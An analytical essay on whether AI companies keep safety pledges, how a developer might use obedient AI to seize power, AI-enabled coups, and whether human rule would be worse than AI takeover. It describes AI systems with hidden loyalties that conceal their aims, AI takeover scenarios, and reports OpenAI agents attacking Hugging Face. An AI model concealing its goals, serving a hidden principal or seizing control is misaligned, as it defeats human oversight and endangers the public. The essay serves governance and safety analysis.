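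In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over the next four years, to a new "superalignment" team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike claimed that the company had not kept its commitment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Altman then reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power to safety.

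The restated pledge was larger than the original because it seemed to cover all the company's computers, not only those it had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it has today will be only about 2 percent of what it has in two years. But the restated pledge was also looser, because "safety" is a much broader category than superalignment, and a company could count routine product tests or filters for harmful requests.

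Leike led the team, so he was in a good position to know what it received. Almost nobody outside OpenAI could tell, because companies don't publish how they divide their chips between projects. In the inequality, d was therefore close to zero until Leike resigned. Keeping the promise also meant giving the team chips that OpenAI could otherwise have used to train or sell models.

### Promises to stop

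When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to pause the development of more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The condition reflects the argument that a pause does little good if equally capable and less careful rivals continue. A sincere altruist could accept that argument, and so could anyone looking for a reason not to stop. But the argument was just as available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Under the new rule, Anthropic would pause only when it was far enough ahead to stop without being overtaken, which is when it would give up the least by pausing. Anthropic withdrew the old pledge before having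 to act on it, so we can't tell whether the company would have kept it.

The new policy relies more on published risk reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its model, but the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. Such reviews make a weak safety argument more embarrassing, but METR can't stop a release.

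Following OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, became expensive in the summer of 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework called for OpenAI to stop further development once a model reached a "critical" level of capability in areas such as hacking. OpenAI also planned to add the necessary safeguards to the framework before any model got there. As its new model Astra approached that level, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and soon afterwards classed Astra as critical in cybersecurity, without having updated the framework.

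OpenAI therefore made a real but temporary sacrifice and worked out its safeguards along the way. It also stopped after an attack that had given it selfish reasons to be careful. Promises written in advance were supposed to keep companies from having to improvise safeguards when billions of dollars were at stake.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. Breaking it can bring penalties under California law. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework omits the promise to stop development at the critical level, which is one of OpenAI's most expensive promises.

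### What companies promised the White House

The White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in 2023, and sixteen eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

These scores partly measure openness, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly, while one that publishes a lot can score well despite breaking a promise nobody can check. OpenAI came first even though its former head of superalignment had accused it of not supplying the computing power it had promised. The researchers criticised the commitments for vague wording and the White House for creating no way to monitor them. More than two years later, much of what the companies had done was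 still uncertain.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page successor, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company is to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all three. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it provides for no common auditor or single testing method.

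Like the 2023 commitments, the accord at first gave no way to tell when a company was late. Officials and the companies partly fixed this on 3 December by agreeing on dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They would have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" for their board committees to review compliance by then. Journalists can now check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is harder for them to check whether the auditor is any good.

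### Outside evaluators

Amodei had made a more ambitious proposal on 12 September 2026, which was for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. He committed Anthropic to this whether or not other companies followed, and Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do it too.

Anthropic's first choice for an embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator who hopes for more work from a company has a reason to soften its criticism.

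Amodei had also said evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

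On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Four weeks later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms, using CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

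| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices in general | Agreed questions, such as misbehaviour in one large training run |
| Access | Broadly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Selected models, data and monitoring records, but no internal Slack messages |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
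| Publication | No prior approval, and redactions only in narrow categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to report what employees tell it |

The terms Anthropic gives METR come close to the September pledge, at least as Anthropic describes them. Other evaluators get weaker terms, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish.

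OpenAI's agreements fall short of employee-like access. thezvi points out that none of its four assessors is responsible for checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". He isn't a neutral judge, because OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

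OpenAI presented its safety agreements with four firms as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which asks for much less. Some evaluators had said earlier that companies' reluctance to share access and information held back evaluation more than any shortage of evaluators. Even an evaluator who sees everything might miss a danger, because tests often fail to predict how AI systems behave in the real world, as researchers told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

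### Why some promises held

OpenAI appointed the second nonprofit-only director on time, and Anthropic gave METR access within five weeks. Both promises were specific enough for outsiders to notice if the company broke them. OpenAI was also accountable to two attorneys general for its promise about the director, while Leike's team had no outsiders to help hold OpenAI to its promise. Anthropic's pledge to pause was also fairly specific, but the company could rewrite it without anyone's permission.

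Companies kept the promises that burdened them little and abandoned or weakened the burdensome ones. The size of the burden explains this record nearly as well as whether somebody could check and enforce the promises. A director costs a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars almost nothing. Six evaluators may embarrass a company or learn its secrets, but they don't use up a fifth of its chips or let a rival overtake it. Kolter's delays and OpenAI's summer pause are the best counterexamples, though how much the delays hurt the company is unknown, and it had plenty of selfish reasons for the pause.

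A self-interested company would have much the same record. The METR agreement is modest evidence that Anthropic cares somewhat more about safety than such a company would, because no law required the agreement and OpenAI offered less under similar pressure. If an altruistic company had a 70 percent chance of giving such access, and a self-interested company had a 40 percent chance of giving it to look trustworthy, then by Bayes' rule the probability that Anthropic is altruistic would rise from 50 to 64 percent.

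The costliest promise is still OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI. Under its agreement with California, OpenAI must keep publishing the Charter that contains this pledge. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the pledge still stands and to explain how the company would carry it out.

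## What if a developer wants power over everyone else?

A self-interested developer can get what it wants while everyone else becomes richer and lives longer, but someone who wants to rule wants other people to lose their independence. Wanting to rule also makes him a more dangerous competitor. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, his enmity towards his rivals is close to 1, because a rival's success would make him that rival's subject.

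A person who wants to dominate others isn't necessarily malevolent. He might seize power because he believes nobody else can be trusted with it, and he might sincerely wish his subjects well.

### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

Alignment research helps both kind and greedy developers, since neither wants to lose control of their AI. But if a developer intends to seize power, a reliable AI makes them more likely to succeed.

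Let a be the chance that a very powerful AI obeys its owner, and m the chance that an owner with an obedient AI would use it to seize power. Let k be how bad his rule would be, if an AI takeover counts as 1. If we assume for simplicity that a disobedient AI always takes over, the expected harm is

(1 − a) + a × m × k.

Suppose research raises a, the chance that the AI obeys its owner, from 80 to 95 percent, and m, the chance that the owner of an obedient AI seizes power, is 10 percent. The chance of an AI takeover falls from 20 to 5 percent, while the chance of a human takeover rises from 8 to 9.5 percent. If human rule would be k times as bad as AI rule, the research is worth doing unless k is more than ten. In general, making AI more obedient helps as long as m × k is below 1. If the owner is certain to seize power, it helps only if the owner would rule better than the AI.

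Other safety advice can backfire in the same way. In Polborn's model, a single developer would be safest because it has nobody to race. But merging all the companies into one project would also remove the rivals who might stop its leader. Secrecy keeps dangerous models away from terrorists, but it can also keep legislators from learning what a company's leaders can do. A long lead gives a careful company time for tests, but it also means that nobody can match a ruthless company for months.

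*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes this as a conflict between control and distribution. The essay's author has ties to OpenAI and Harvard but writes in a personal capacity. The author accepts some restrictions on AI but wants them to be narrow and aimed at measurable risks, arguing that broad limits on access or competition would concentrate power. This conclusion also suits companies that want to sell AI widely, though it may still be right.

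### How many people would abuse such power

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that cruel and callous leaders are a neglected danger to humanity's future. Its main examples are Hitler, Mao and Stalin. It focuses on four "dark" traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating people for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. People with one of these traits tend to have the others, so some psychologists believe in a general "dark factor", much like general intelligence.

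Althaus and Baumann expect such people to reach power more often than others do. Machiavellians and narcissists tend to crave power and fame, and their willingness to deceive people may help them get both. The most dangerous ones have enough self-control to stay out of prison and enough cunning to fake their answers to a personality questionnaire. Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop tests that are hard to game, perhaps by asking candidates' former colleagues about them. Their worst case is a dictator like Stalin with an obedient AI and the technology to live forever.

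They acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extreme ideologies may explain atrocities better than personality does. They are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders worsen broad risks such as war between great powers.

A later study that Althaus co-wrote, *What is malevolence?* (2024), collects estimates of how common such people are. It defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being, or to fail to value it, and treats this tendency as a matter of degree. As the table shows, the estimates depend heavily on where researchers set the threshold.

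| Condition and how researchers counted it | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, all tests combined | Adults, mostly in Western countries | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy, on a checklist that emphasises crime | Adults, mostly in Western countries | 1.2% |
| Psychopathy | Managers, executives and some other professionals | 12.9% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, if at least one symptom causes problems | US adults | 6.2% |
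| Narcissistic personality disorder, if every symptom counted causes problems | The same US adults | 1.0% |

The study also reports the answers of more than 37,000 people to a questionnaire on the dark factor. Nearly 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 percent said they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two. Of the more than two million people who took the questionnaire on its public website, about 3 percent scored at least as high as someone who agrees with every dark statement.

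Even a rate of 3 percent matters when a few people hold great power. If six companies each had a leader drawn at random from the website's users, the chance that at least one had a score that high would be 17 percent. If leaders were three times as likely as other people to have such a score, the chance would be 43 percent.

There is some evidence that dark traits are more common among the powerful. Candidates for German state parliaments scored at least half a point higher than German students on a five-point scale. But psychopathy is also linked to prison and homelessness, and narcissists often lose support once people get to know them. A study that followed 1,526 people found only a weak link between narcissism and supervising others at work.

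These figures are a poor guide to AI executives, whom none of the surveys singled out. The website's users chose to take the test, and a clever malevolent person would lie if his career depended on the result. In an online discussion of *What is malevolence?*, one reader who had scored very low doubted that he would behave as well in real life as his answers suggested. The traits are also hard to tell apart. *Reimagining Malevolence*, a review of the research, notes that attempts to separate sadism from psychopathy have mostly failed. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, only "sometimes" recommends work on malevolent actors, because it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

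Dark traits can also coexist with sincere moral beliefs. Some of the people behind *What is malevolence?* took up the subject after dealing with narcissistic and manipulative members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible. Devotion to AI safety therefore doesn't guarantee that someone can be trusted with absolute power.

One commenter thought that individual cruelty matters less than impunity. Ordinary people took part in colonialism for centuries, and the kind ones didn't stop it. One of the study's authors agreed that incentives and ideology may matter more overall, but pointed out that King Leopold II's personal rule over the Congo was so brutal that other colonial powers objected. If the commenter is right, screening out cruel leaders won't help much, because ordinary ones will also do terrible things when nobody can punish them. Limits on a leader's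 power would help either way.

### Money as the simpler explanation

Some people familiar with AI safety doubt that a wish to dominate explains much of what developers do. They think most senior executives, such as Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, want profits, market share and higher margins, as chief executives usually do. They consider Elon Musk, who fears what rivals would do with AI, unusual. Brockman's private notes about making billions also fit their view.

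Others reply that many conventional executives don't expect AGI, while several leaders who do expect it worry about who will control it. A person who fears that a rival will dominate may try to get control first, even if he would rather nobody had it.

The desire for money seems to explain most of the known conduct of AI companies, including OpenAI's removal of its cap on profits. But the desire for power may grow with the opportunity to gain it. A chief executive might replace employees with obedient AI systems because they are cheaper, and only later realise that nobody is left who could refuse his orders. So m depends on the institutions around him as well as on his character.

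### A coup without followers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine these institutions in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced these people might obey a single leader. Companies and armies could end up with such systems through decisions that seem reasonable at the time. For example, a company might train its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction because ethical limits would slow them down. An army might rush robots into service during a crisis without settling whether they should obey the law or the head of state when the two conflict.

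AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while serving somebody else. Researchers have already built simple demonstrations of AI that conceals its aims. Today, it would be hard to put a hidden loyalty into a major model without colleagues noticing. If AI systems took over most of a company's research, few people would be left to notice, and the loyalty could pass into later systems, including those that governments and armies buy.

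The third danger is that only a few people will have access to the most powerful AI. Rising costs may drive companies out of the race, and a government may merge the rest for security. Inside a company, executives could demand an unrestricted model for themselves while employees and the public get weaker ones. They might also hide how capable their best model is.

An elected leader could begin a takeover without soldiers, using AI for surveillance, propaganda and selective prosecution while gradually removing the checks on his power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar compare this with the politics of oil states. If a government can fund itself with taxes from a few AI companies, it has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper.

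The researchers propose that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone install hidden loyalties. No individual should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies should buy AI from several independent suppliers. Outside auditors should look for hidden loyalties, and a company's security should restrain its own executives as well as thieves. Companies should also tell outsiders what their models can do, and share the most powerful capabilities with several independent parties. Governments should avoid merging AI projects unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

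These proposals ease the conflict over secrecy, since a company can guard a model from thieves while telling legislators what the model can do. But some conflict remains, because every additional group with access to a dangerous model might misuse it or let it be stolen.

A powerful leader might also remove the safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar answer that some safeguards would be hard for a leader to remove alone, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. They add that even powerful people should want protection while they don't know who will end up with the most power.

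This last argument depends on each developer's chance of seizing power. Suppose that without safeguards, one of five equally strong rivals is certain to seize it. Each rival then has a 20 percent chance of ruling and an 80 percent chance of being ruled, so he should prefer safeguards unless he thinks ruling would be more than four times as good as being ruled would be bad. If he gains a lead that raises his chance of ruling to 60 percent, he will oppose safeguards as long as he thinks ruling would be more than two-thirds as good as being ruled would be bad. The rivals are therefore much more likely to agree to safeguards before anyone is clearly ahead.

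### When the government is the ruthless party

A president or a general may also abuse AI. Forethought lists heads of state, military officials and the heads of AI projects among the most likely leaders of a coup. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* imagines AI tax officials who would never leak, resign or refuse to pursue the government's opponents. Its author worries that existing laws don't anticipate such officials, and that legislatures and courts are adopting AI more slowly than the executive branch they are supposed to check.

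Companies can sometimes restrain a government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to write limits on government use into their contracts, since a government can't rewrite a contract alone. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how weak this protection may be, because a government has a lot of bargaining power when it can punish one supplier and turn to another.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up* also rejects the idea that an AI's good character can prevent a seizure of power. A human official can go home, read the news and realise what his work is for, but an AI in a classified system may see only the task it is given. Even if it could see more, the essay argues, it shouldn't leak secrets on its own judgement. The essay recommends using AI to monitor officials instead. An AI monitor can read every document, and because its operators can erase its memory afterwards, it can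 safely see more secrets than a human inspector.

AI that refuses clearly illegal orders and AI that monitors officials could work together. But refusals are hard to design for a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about the law, and monitoring fails if nobody has the power to act on the findings. A law that gives the government more control over AI companies can restrain a ruthless company, but it can also strengthen a ruthless government.

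### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

The remaining term in the formula is k, which compares a human takeover with an AI takeover. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, although he calls the piece a rough research note.

He starts by observing that AI models in early 2025 were nicer than most people. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, while companies train AI to be helpful and honest. But an AI that takes over wouldn't be typical, because its training must have failed in some important way. Since we know less about the values of future AI than about human values, that failure could be extreme.

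Davidson replies that an AI takeover mainly shows that developers failed to make the AI cooperative and willing to accept human control. They might still have given it fairly good goals. A human who seizes control of the world is also more likely than most people to be narcissistic, vengeful or sadistic. He might behave better once he had everything he wanted, because he would have less to gain from hurting people. But an AI with strange goals would have no obvious reason to torture anyone for pleasure.

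The weakest part of this argument is its prediction about future AI. Davidson himself warns that companies will increasingly train models on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, which might produce an AI that fills the future with things of no value to people. OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face, which looks more like the behaviour he feared than the niceness his argument starts from.

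In replies to the forum version of the note, one commenter objected that AI models often learn goals quite different from those their trainers wanted. Another was very uncertain but, after reading Davidson's arguments, thought human takeover would be better on average. A third cited an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cooperated in about 65 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, while people cooperated in 37 percent. But the model had no use for the winnings, and in another experiment a group of newer models learned not to cooperate at all.

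If Davidson is right that human rule would be twice as bad as an AI takeover, obedient AI is still worth having unless the owner is more likely than not to seize power. But a few extremely bad rulers could change that. Suppose one would-be ruler in a hundred would use the technology to cause suffering on a vast scale, making his rule a thousand times worse than an AI takeover, while the others would be only as bad as one. The average k is then about 11, and even a 10 percent chance of a human takeover makes m × k greater than 1. These numbers are invented, but they show why Althaus and Baumann worry so much about sadists, even though they are rare.

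A person who tries to take over might also lose power to his own AI. As a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out, someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust it with enormous power, and he can't easily use other people to control it. So even a would-be dictator has a selfish reason to wait until he is sure his AI is obedient.

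## Should rules be written as if everyone were selfish?

A legislator who wants to restrain AI companies can't tell which executives would abuse their power. She could write rules to suit the average executive or as though every executive cared only about himself. Political theorists have argued about this choice for almost three centuries, mostly in relation to kings, parliaments and taxpayers.

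### Hume's maxim and Madison's rivals

The *knave principle* is the maxim that people who design institutions should treat everyone in them as selfish. The philosopher David Hume gave its classic statement in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). In designing a government, he wrote, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who pursues only his private interest. Good rules would make the knave's greed and ambition serve the public. Without them, citizens could rely only on their rulers' goodwill, which Hume considered no security at all.

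Hume found it strange that a maxim should be "true in politics" and "false in fact". He argued that this happens because people behave worse in groups. Honour restrains a man in private life, but a member of a party can count on his own side's approval for whatever helps the party, and he soon learns to ignore its opponents. Assemblies also decide by majority vote, so if self-interest sways the majority, the whole assembly acts as if nobody in it cared about the public.

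Majority voting amplifies the members' prevailing tendency, whether selfish or decent. If each member of a committee of nine independently has a 60 percent chance of voting selfishly, the committee will make a selfish decision 73 percent of the time, and an assembly of 101 such members will do so 98 percent of the time. If each member's chance is 40 percent, those figures fall to 27 and 2 percent. Hume took it for granted that self-interest would always sway the majority.

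Hume's own main example depended on some people being unselfish. The House of Commons controlled the king's money, so it could have taken all power for itself. Hume thought it held back because the king had well-paid offices to give away, which gave many members a personal reason to protect his position. But the king could be sure of a majority only with the help of what Hume called "the honest and disinterested part of the house".

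*The Federalist 51* (1788), probably written by James Madison, took up the problem while defending the proposed US Constitution. If men were angels, he wrote, they would need no government. He thought the main control on a government was its dependence on the people, but he wanted extra precautions. Each branch should have the legal means to resist the others, and its officers should have personal motives to use them. This would make up for "the defect of better motives". Madison's design requires that somebody who can stop an abuse also gains from stopping it, but it doesn't require everyone to be a knave. Anthropic's trustees have some legal power, but because they own no shares, they gain little personally from using it well or badly.

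Some members of the safety community have applied the same principle to AI companies. In one online discussion, a critic argued that systems of power shouldn't depend on powerful people being good, and complained that executives faced no fines or criminal penalties for risking everyone's lives. The critic wanted them at least to answer their opponents in public. Another participant thought that fear for their own lives restrained executives far more than a debate could, since they could attend a debate and go straight back to work. The critic answered that high stakes usually make people rationalise more, because they are under greater pressure. That may be true, but the other participant is right about debates, because a public debate restrains only executives who care what their critics think and so wouldn't restrain a knave.

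### Harm that grows faster than misconduct

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defended the knave principle in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They compared a constitution to a building contract. A woman who hires a builder will choose one she trusts, but her lawyer will still write the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract is there in case he turns out to be one.

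Their most original argument is that harm grows faster than misconduct. Suppose half of all monopolists charge the most profitable price and the other half charge the competitive price. If each profit-seeker causes a loss of 100 to society, the average loss is 50. With a straight demand curve, the loss grows with the square of the deviation from the competitive price, so an economist who assumed that every monopolist charged the average of the two prices would estimate a loss of only 25.

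The gap is even wider when misconduct is rare. Suppose nine actors behave perfectly and a tenth deviates by 10. If harm is the square of the deviation, the total harm is 100. The average deviation is 1, but ten actors who each deviated by 1 would cause only 10 in total. A legislator who planned for the average actor would overlook nine-tenths of the harm.

But this argument doesn't justify treating everyone as a complete knave. Ten actors who each deviated by about 3.2 would cause a harm of 100, so a legislator who assumed that much misconduct would get the total right. If she assumed that all ten deviated by 10, she would expect a harm of 1,000, ten times too much. Brennan and Buchanan concluded that she should assume conduct somewhat worse than the average, though they thought it might often be reasonable to assume close to pure self-interest.

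Assuming too much misconduct leads to strict rules that also stop people from doing good. A constitutional ban on budget deficits would restrain reckless politicians, but it might also prevent a far-sighted one from stabilising the economy.

Brennan and Buchanan also believed that bad conduct spreads. In one of their games, a player values another person's dollar at ten cents, so her w, as defined in the safeguard example, is 0.1. She cooperates only if she expects at least 90 percent of the people she meets to cooperate. A few selfish players can therefore make a mildly altruistic majority behave selfishly, and a rule that restrains those few helps everyone else act on their better motives. Some defenders of the maxim go further and argue that rules written for knaves make politicians more virtuous.

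Powerful positions may also attract people who would abuse them. If a government auctioned a monopoly, the highest bidder would probably be someone who planned to exploit it fully. Brennan and Buchanan expected contests for political office to work similarly. So even if most people are decent, a legislator has reason to expect worse from those who fight hardest for power.

Kogelmann (2015) argues in *Modeling the individual for constitutional choice* that every existing defence of the selfish model fails, including the one based on increasing harm. The objection researchers have tested most is that rules written for knaves may make decent people behave worse.

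### What a fine did to late parents

Classical economists thought that good laws could harness selfish motives for public ends. Bowles (2005) quotes the writer Bernard Mandeville, who imagined a society in which "the worst of all the multitude did something for the common good". This approach assumes that a penalty makes misconduct less attractive without changing people's consciences. But fines, payments or open distrust can weaken people's willingness to do right, an effect called *crowding out*.

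The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran the best-known test, which they described in *A Fine is a Price* (2000). They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, but their contracts didn't specify what would happen if parents came late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres cancelled the fine after week 16.

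| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini couldn't decide between two explanations. Perhaps parents had felt they were taking advantage of a kind teacher, and the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy without guilt. Or perhaps the parents were entirely selfish, and had avoided coming late too often because they didn't know how the centre would react and thought it might even expel their child. In that case, they had less to fear once they learned that the penalty was only 10 shekels.

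If the parents were selfish all along, the experiment isn't evidence of crowding out, because they had no better motive to lose. A follow-up fits this explanation slightly better. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini found that lateness rose again under the same fine, and rose more in families who had often been late before. If the fine had mainly removed guilt, we might expect the largest change among parents who had been punctual. But lateness may have risen more among parents who were often late simply because they had more to gain from a cheap extra hour.

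Other researchers have found the opposite effect. In an online survey about a similar day-care centre, a fine made respondents less inclined to come late, and they returned to their earlier answers when the fine ended. An imaginary fine is weaker evidence than a real one, but a real fine also reduced lateness in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups at the town's 32 centres fell from about 159 a month to 96.

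Asnières had consulted parents before introducing the fine, and it emphasised the trouble that lateness caused staff rather than the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Because the town did all this at once, nobody knows which measure mattered most. Consultation might have protected parents' sense of duty. The threat of exclusion would have worked on selfish parents too, since they could no longer assume that a fine was the worst that could happen.

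Small incentives seem especially likely to backfire. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. Bohnet and Frey found in a laboratory experiment that people kept contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not in between. A penalty can be worse than none if it is too small to deter anyone but still makes people treat a duty as a transaction.

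### Taxpayers and trust

In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, the economist Bruno Frey (1997) used this evidence to argue against Hume. He held that laws must be strict enough to deter people who would exploit them, but should still convey trust in citizens and politicians. Without that trust, people may lose the goodwill towards the state that makes them obey when nobody is looking.

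*Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) describes how this might happen. If a rule feels controlling, people stop drawing on their own motivation, since the rule already forces them to act. If it implies that nobody recognises their good intentions, their self-esteem suffers and they care less about doing well. A rule that people find supportive can strengthen their motivation, especially if they helped to make it.

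Frey and his colleagues drew their evidence from Swiss cantons' tax data for 1965, 1970 and 1978. In cantons where citizens had the most power to vote directly on laws, the share of income people concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average. In cantons where citizens mostly left decisions to representatives, it was 4 points above the average. These figures account for differences in audits, fines, tax rates and income.

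The cantons may still have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, and people who trust one another may be more willing both to pay tax and to share power. Frey and colleagues also report that neither audits nor fines had a statistically significant effect, but their data don't show that deterrence fails. In one of their two analyses, more audits went with less concealment, and the effect was very close to significance (t = −1.98, against a threshold of about −2.02). Feld and Frey later surveyed the tax authorities of all 26 cantons and found that those in cantons with stronger voting rights treated taxpayers differently, so how officials behave might matter as much as the constitution.

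Samuel Bowles, reviewing economic experiments, concluded that policies designed to harness self-interest may be counterproductive if some citizens aren't selfish. One of his main examples is the Haifa day-care study, where the parents may have been selfish all along. In a broader survey, Frey found compelling evidence for crowding out, but claimed only that it can outweigh the ordinary effect of a price "in specific cases". So we should expect most penalties to reduce misconduct, though perhaps by less than an economist would predict.

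Whether crowding out defeats the knave principle depends on how harm grows with deviation. Suppose a strict rule cuts one knave's deviation from 10 to 5, but annoys nine good actors so much that each starts deviating by 1. If harm is proportional to deviation, total harm rises from 10 to 14, so the rule backfires. If harm is the square of deviation, total harm falls from 100 to 34, and the rule would backfire only if each of the nine deviated by more than about 2.9. So crowding out is a strong objection to harsh penalties for small offences, but a much weaker one where a single bad actor could do enormous damage.

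### Do companies have a conscience to lose?

Osterloh and Frey extended the argument to business in *Corporate Governance for Crooks*, which made a case for "corporate virtue". But a large company, unlike a parent or a taxpayer, has lawyers who work out what a breach would cost, so it probably treats many fines as prices already. If Hume was right about groups, executives also feel less shame when they act for a company than when they act for themselves, which leaves less virtue for a fine to crowd out.

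The selfish explanation of the Haifa result applies to companies more easily than the one about guilt. Suppose a company thinks that a serious accident would bring a 10 percent chance of a ban that would cost it $10 billion. Its expected loss is $1 billion, so it would pay for a $50 million safeguard that reliably prevented the accident. Then a new law sets a fine of $10 million for such accidents, and the company concludes that nothing worse will happen. It now expects to lose only $10 million from an accident, so it no longer has a selfish reason to buy the safeguard. The law has made the company less careful, even though guilt played no part in its decision. A legislator can avoid this by making clear that paying the fine doesn't protect a company from worse penalties.

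A company's employees have consciences, and engineers who think of safety as part of their job may report a worrying test result that no law requires them to mention. If every such report could become evidence for a prosecutor, managers may tell engineers to speak to a lawyer first. Rules written as if everyone were selfish could therefore make employees less candid, which matters because outsiders depend on them to learn what is happening inside an AI company. OpenAI's staff reportedly stopped its leaders from playing world powers against one another, though no law required them to. A rule that protects employees who report dangers restrains selfish executives without treating engineers as suspects.

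Frey's advice to let people take part in making rules is riskier with companies. Swiss citizens who vote on taxes decide as a public how much to pay for services they use. But if a few companies help write the rules that will bind them, they may shape those rules to serve themselves, which is called *regulatory capture*. A legislator could consult companies about how a rule would work in practice without letting them decide how strict it should be.

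### Rules for people inclined to comply

The philosopher Philip Pettit offered an alternative to the knave principle in *Republicanism* (1997). He thought most people don't constantly calculate what would benefit them. They act from habit, or because something seems fair or part of their job, and begin to calculate only when their interests are clearly under threat. Heavy penalties aimed at knaves draw everyone's attention to those interests. The penalties also deprive honest people of credit for obeying, since onlookers will assume they obeyed out of fear.

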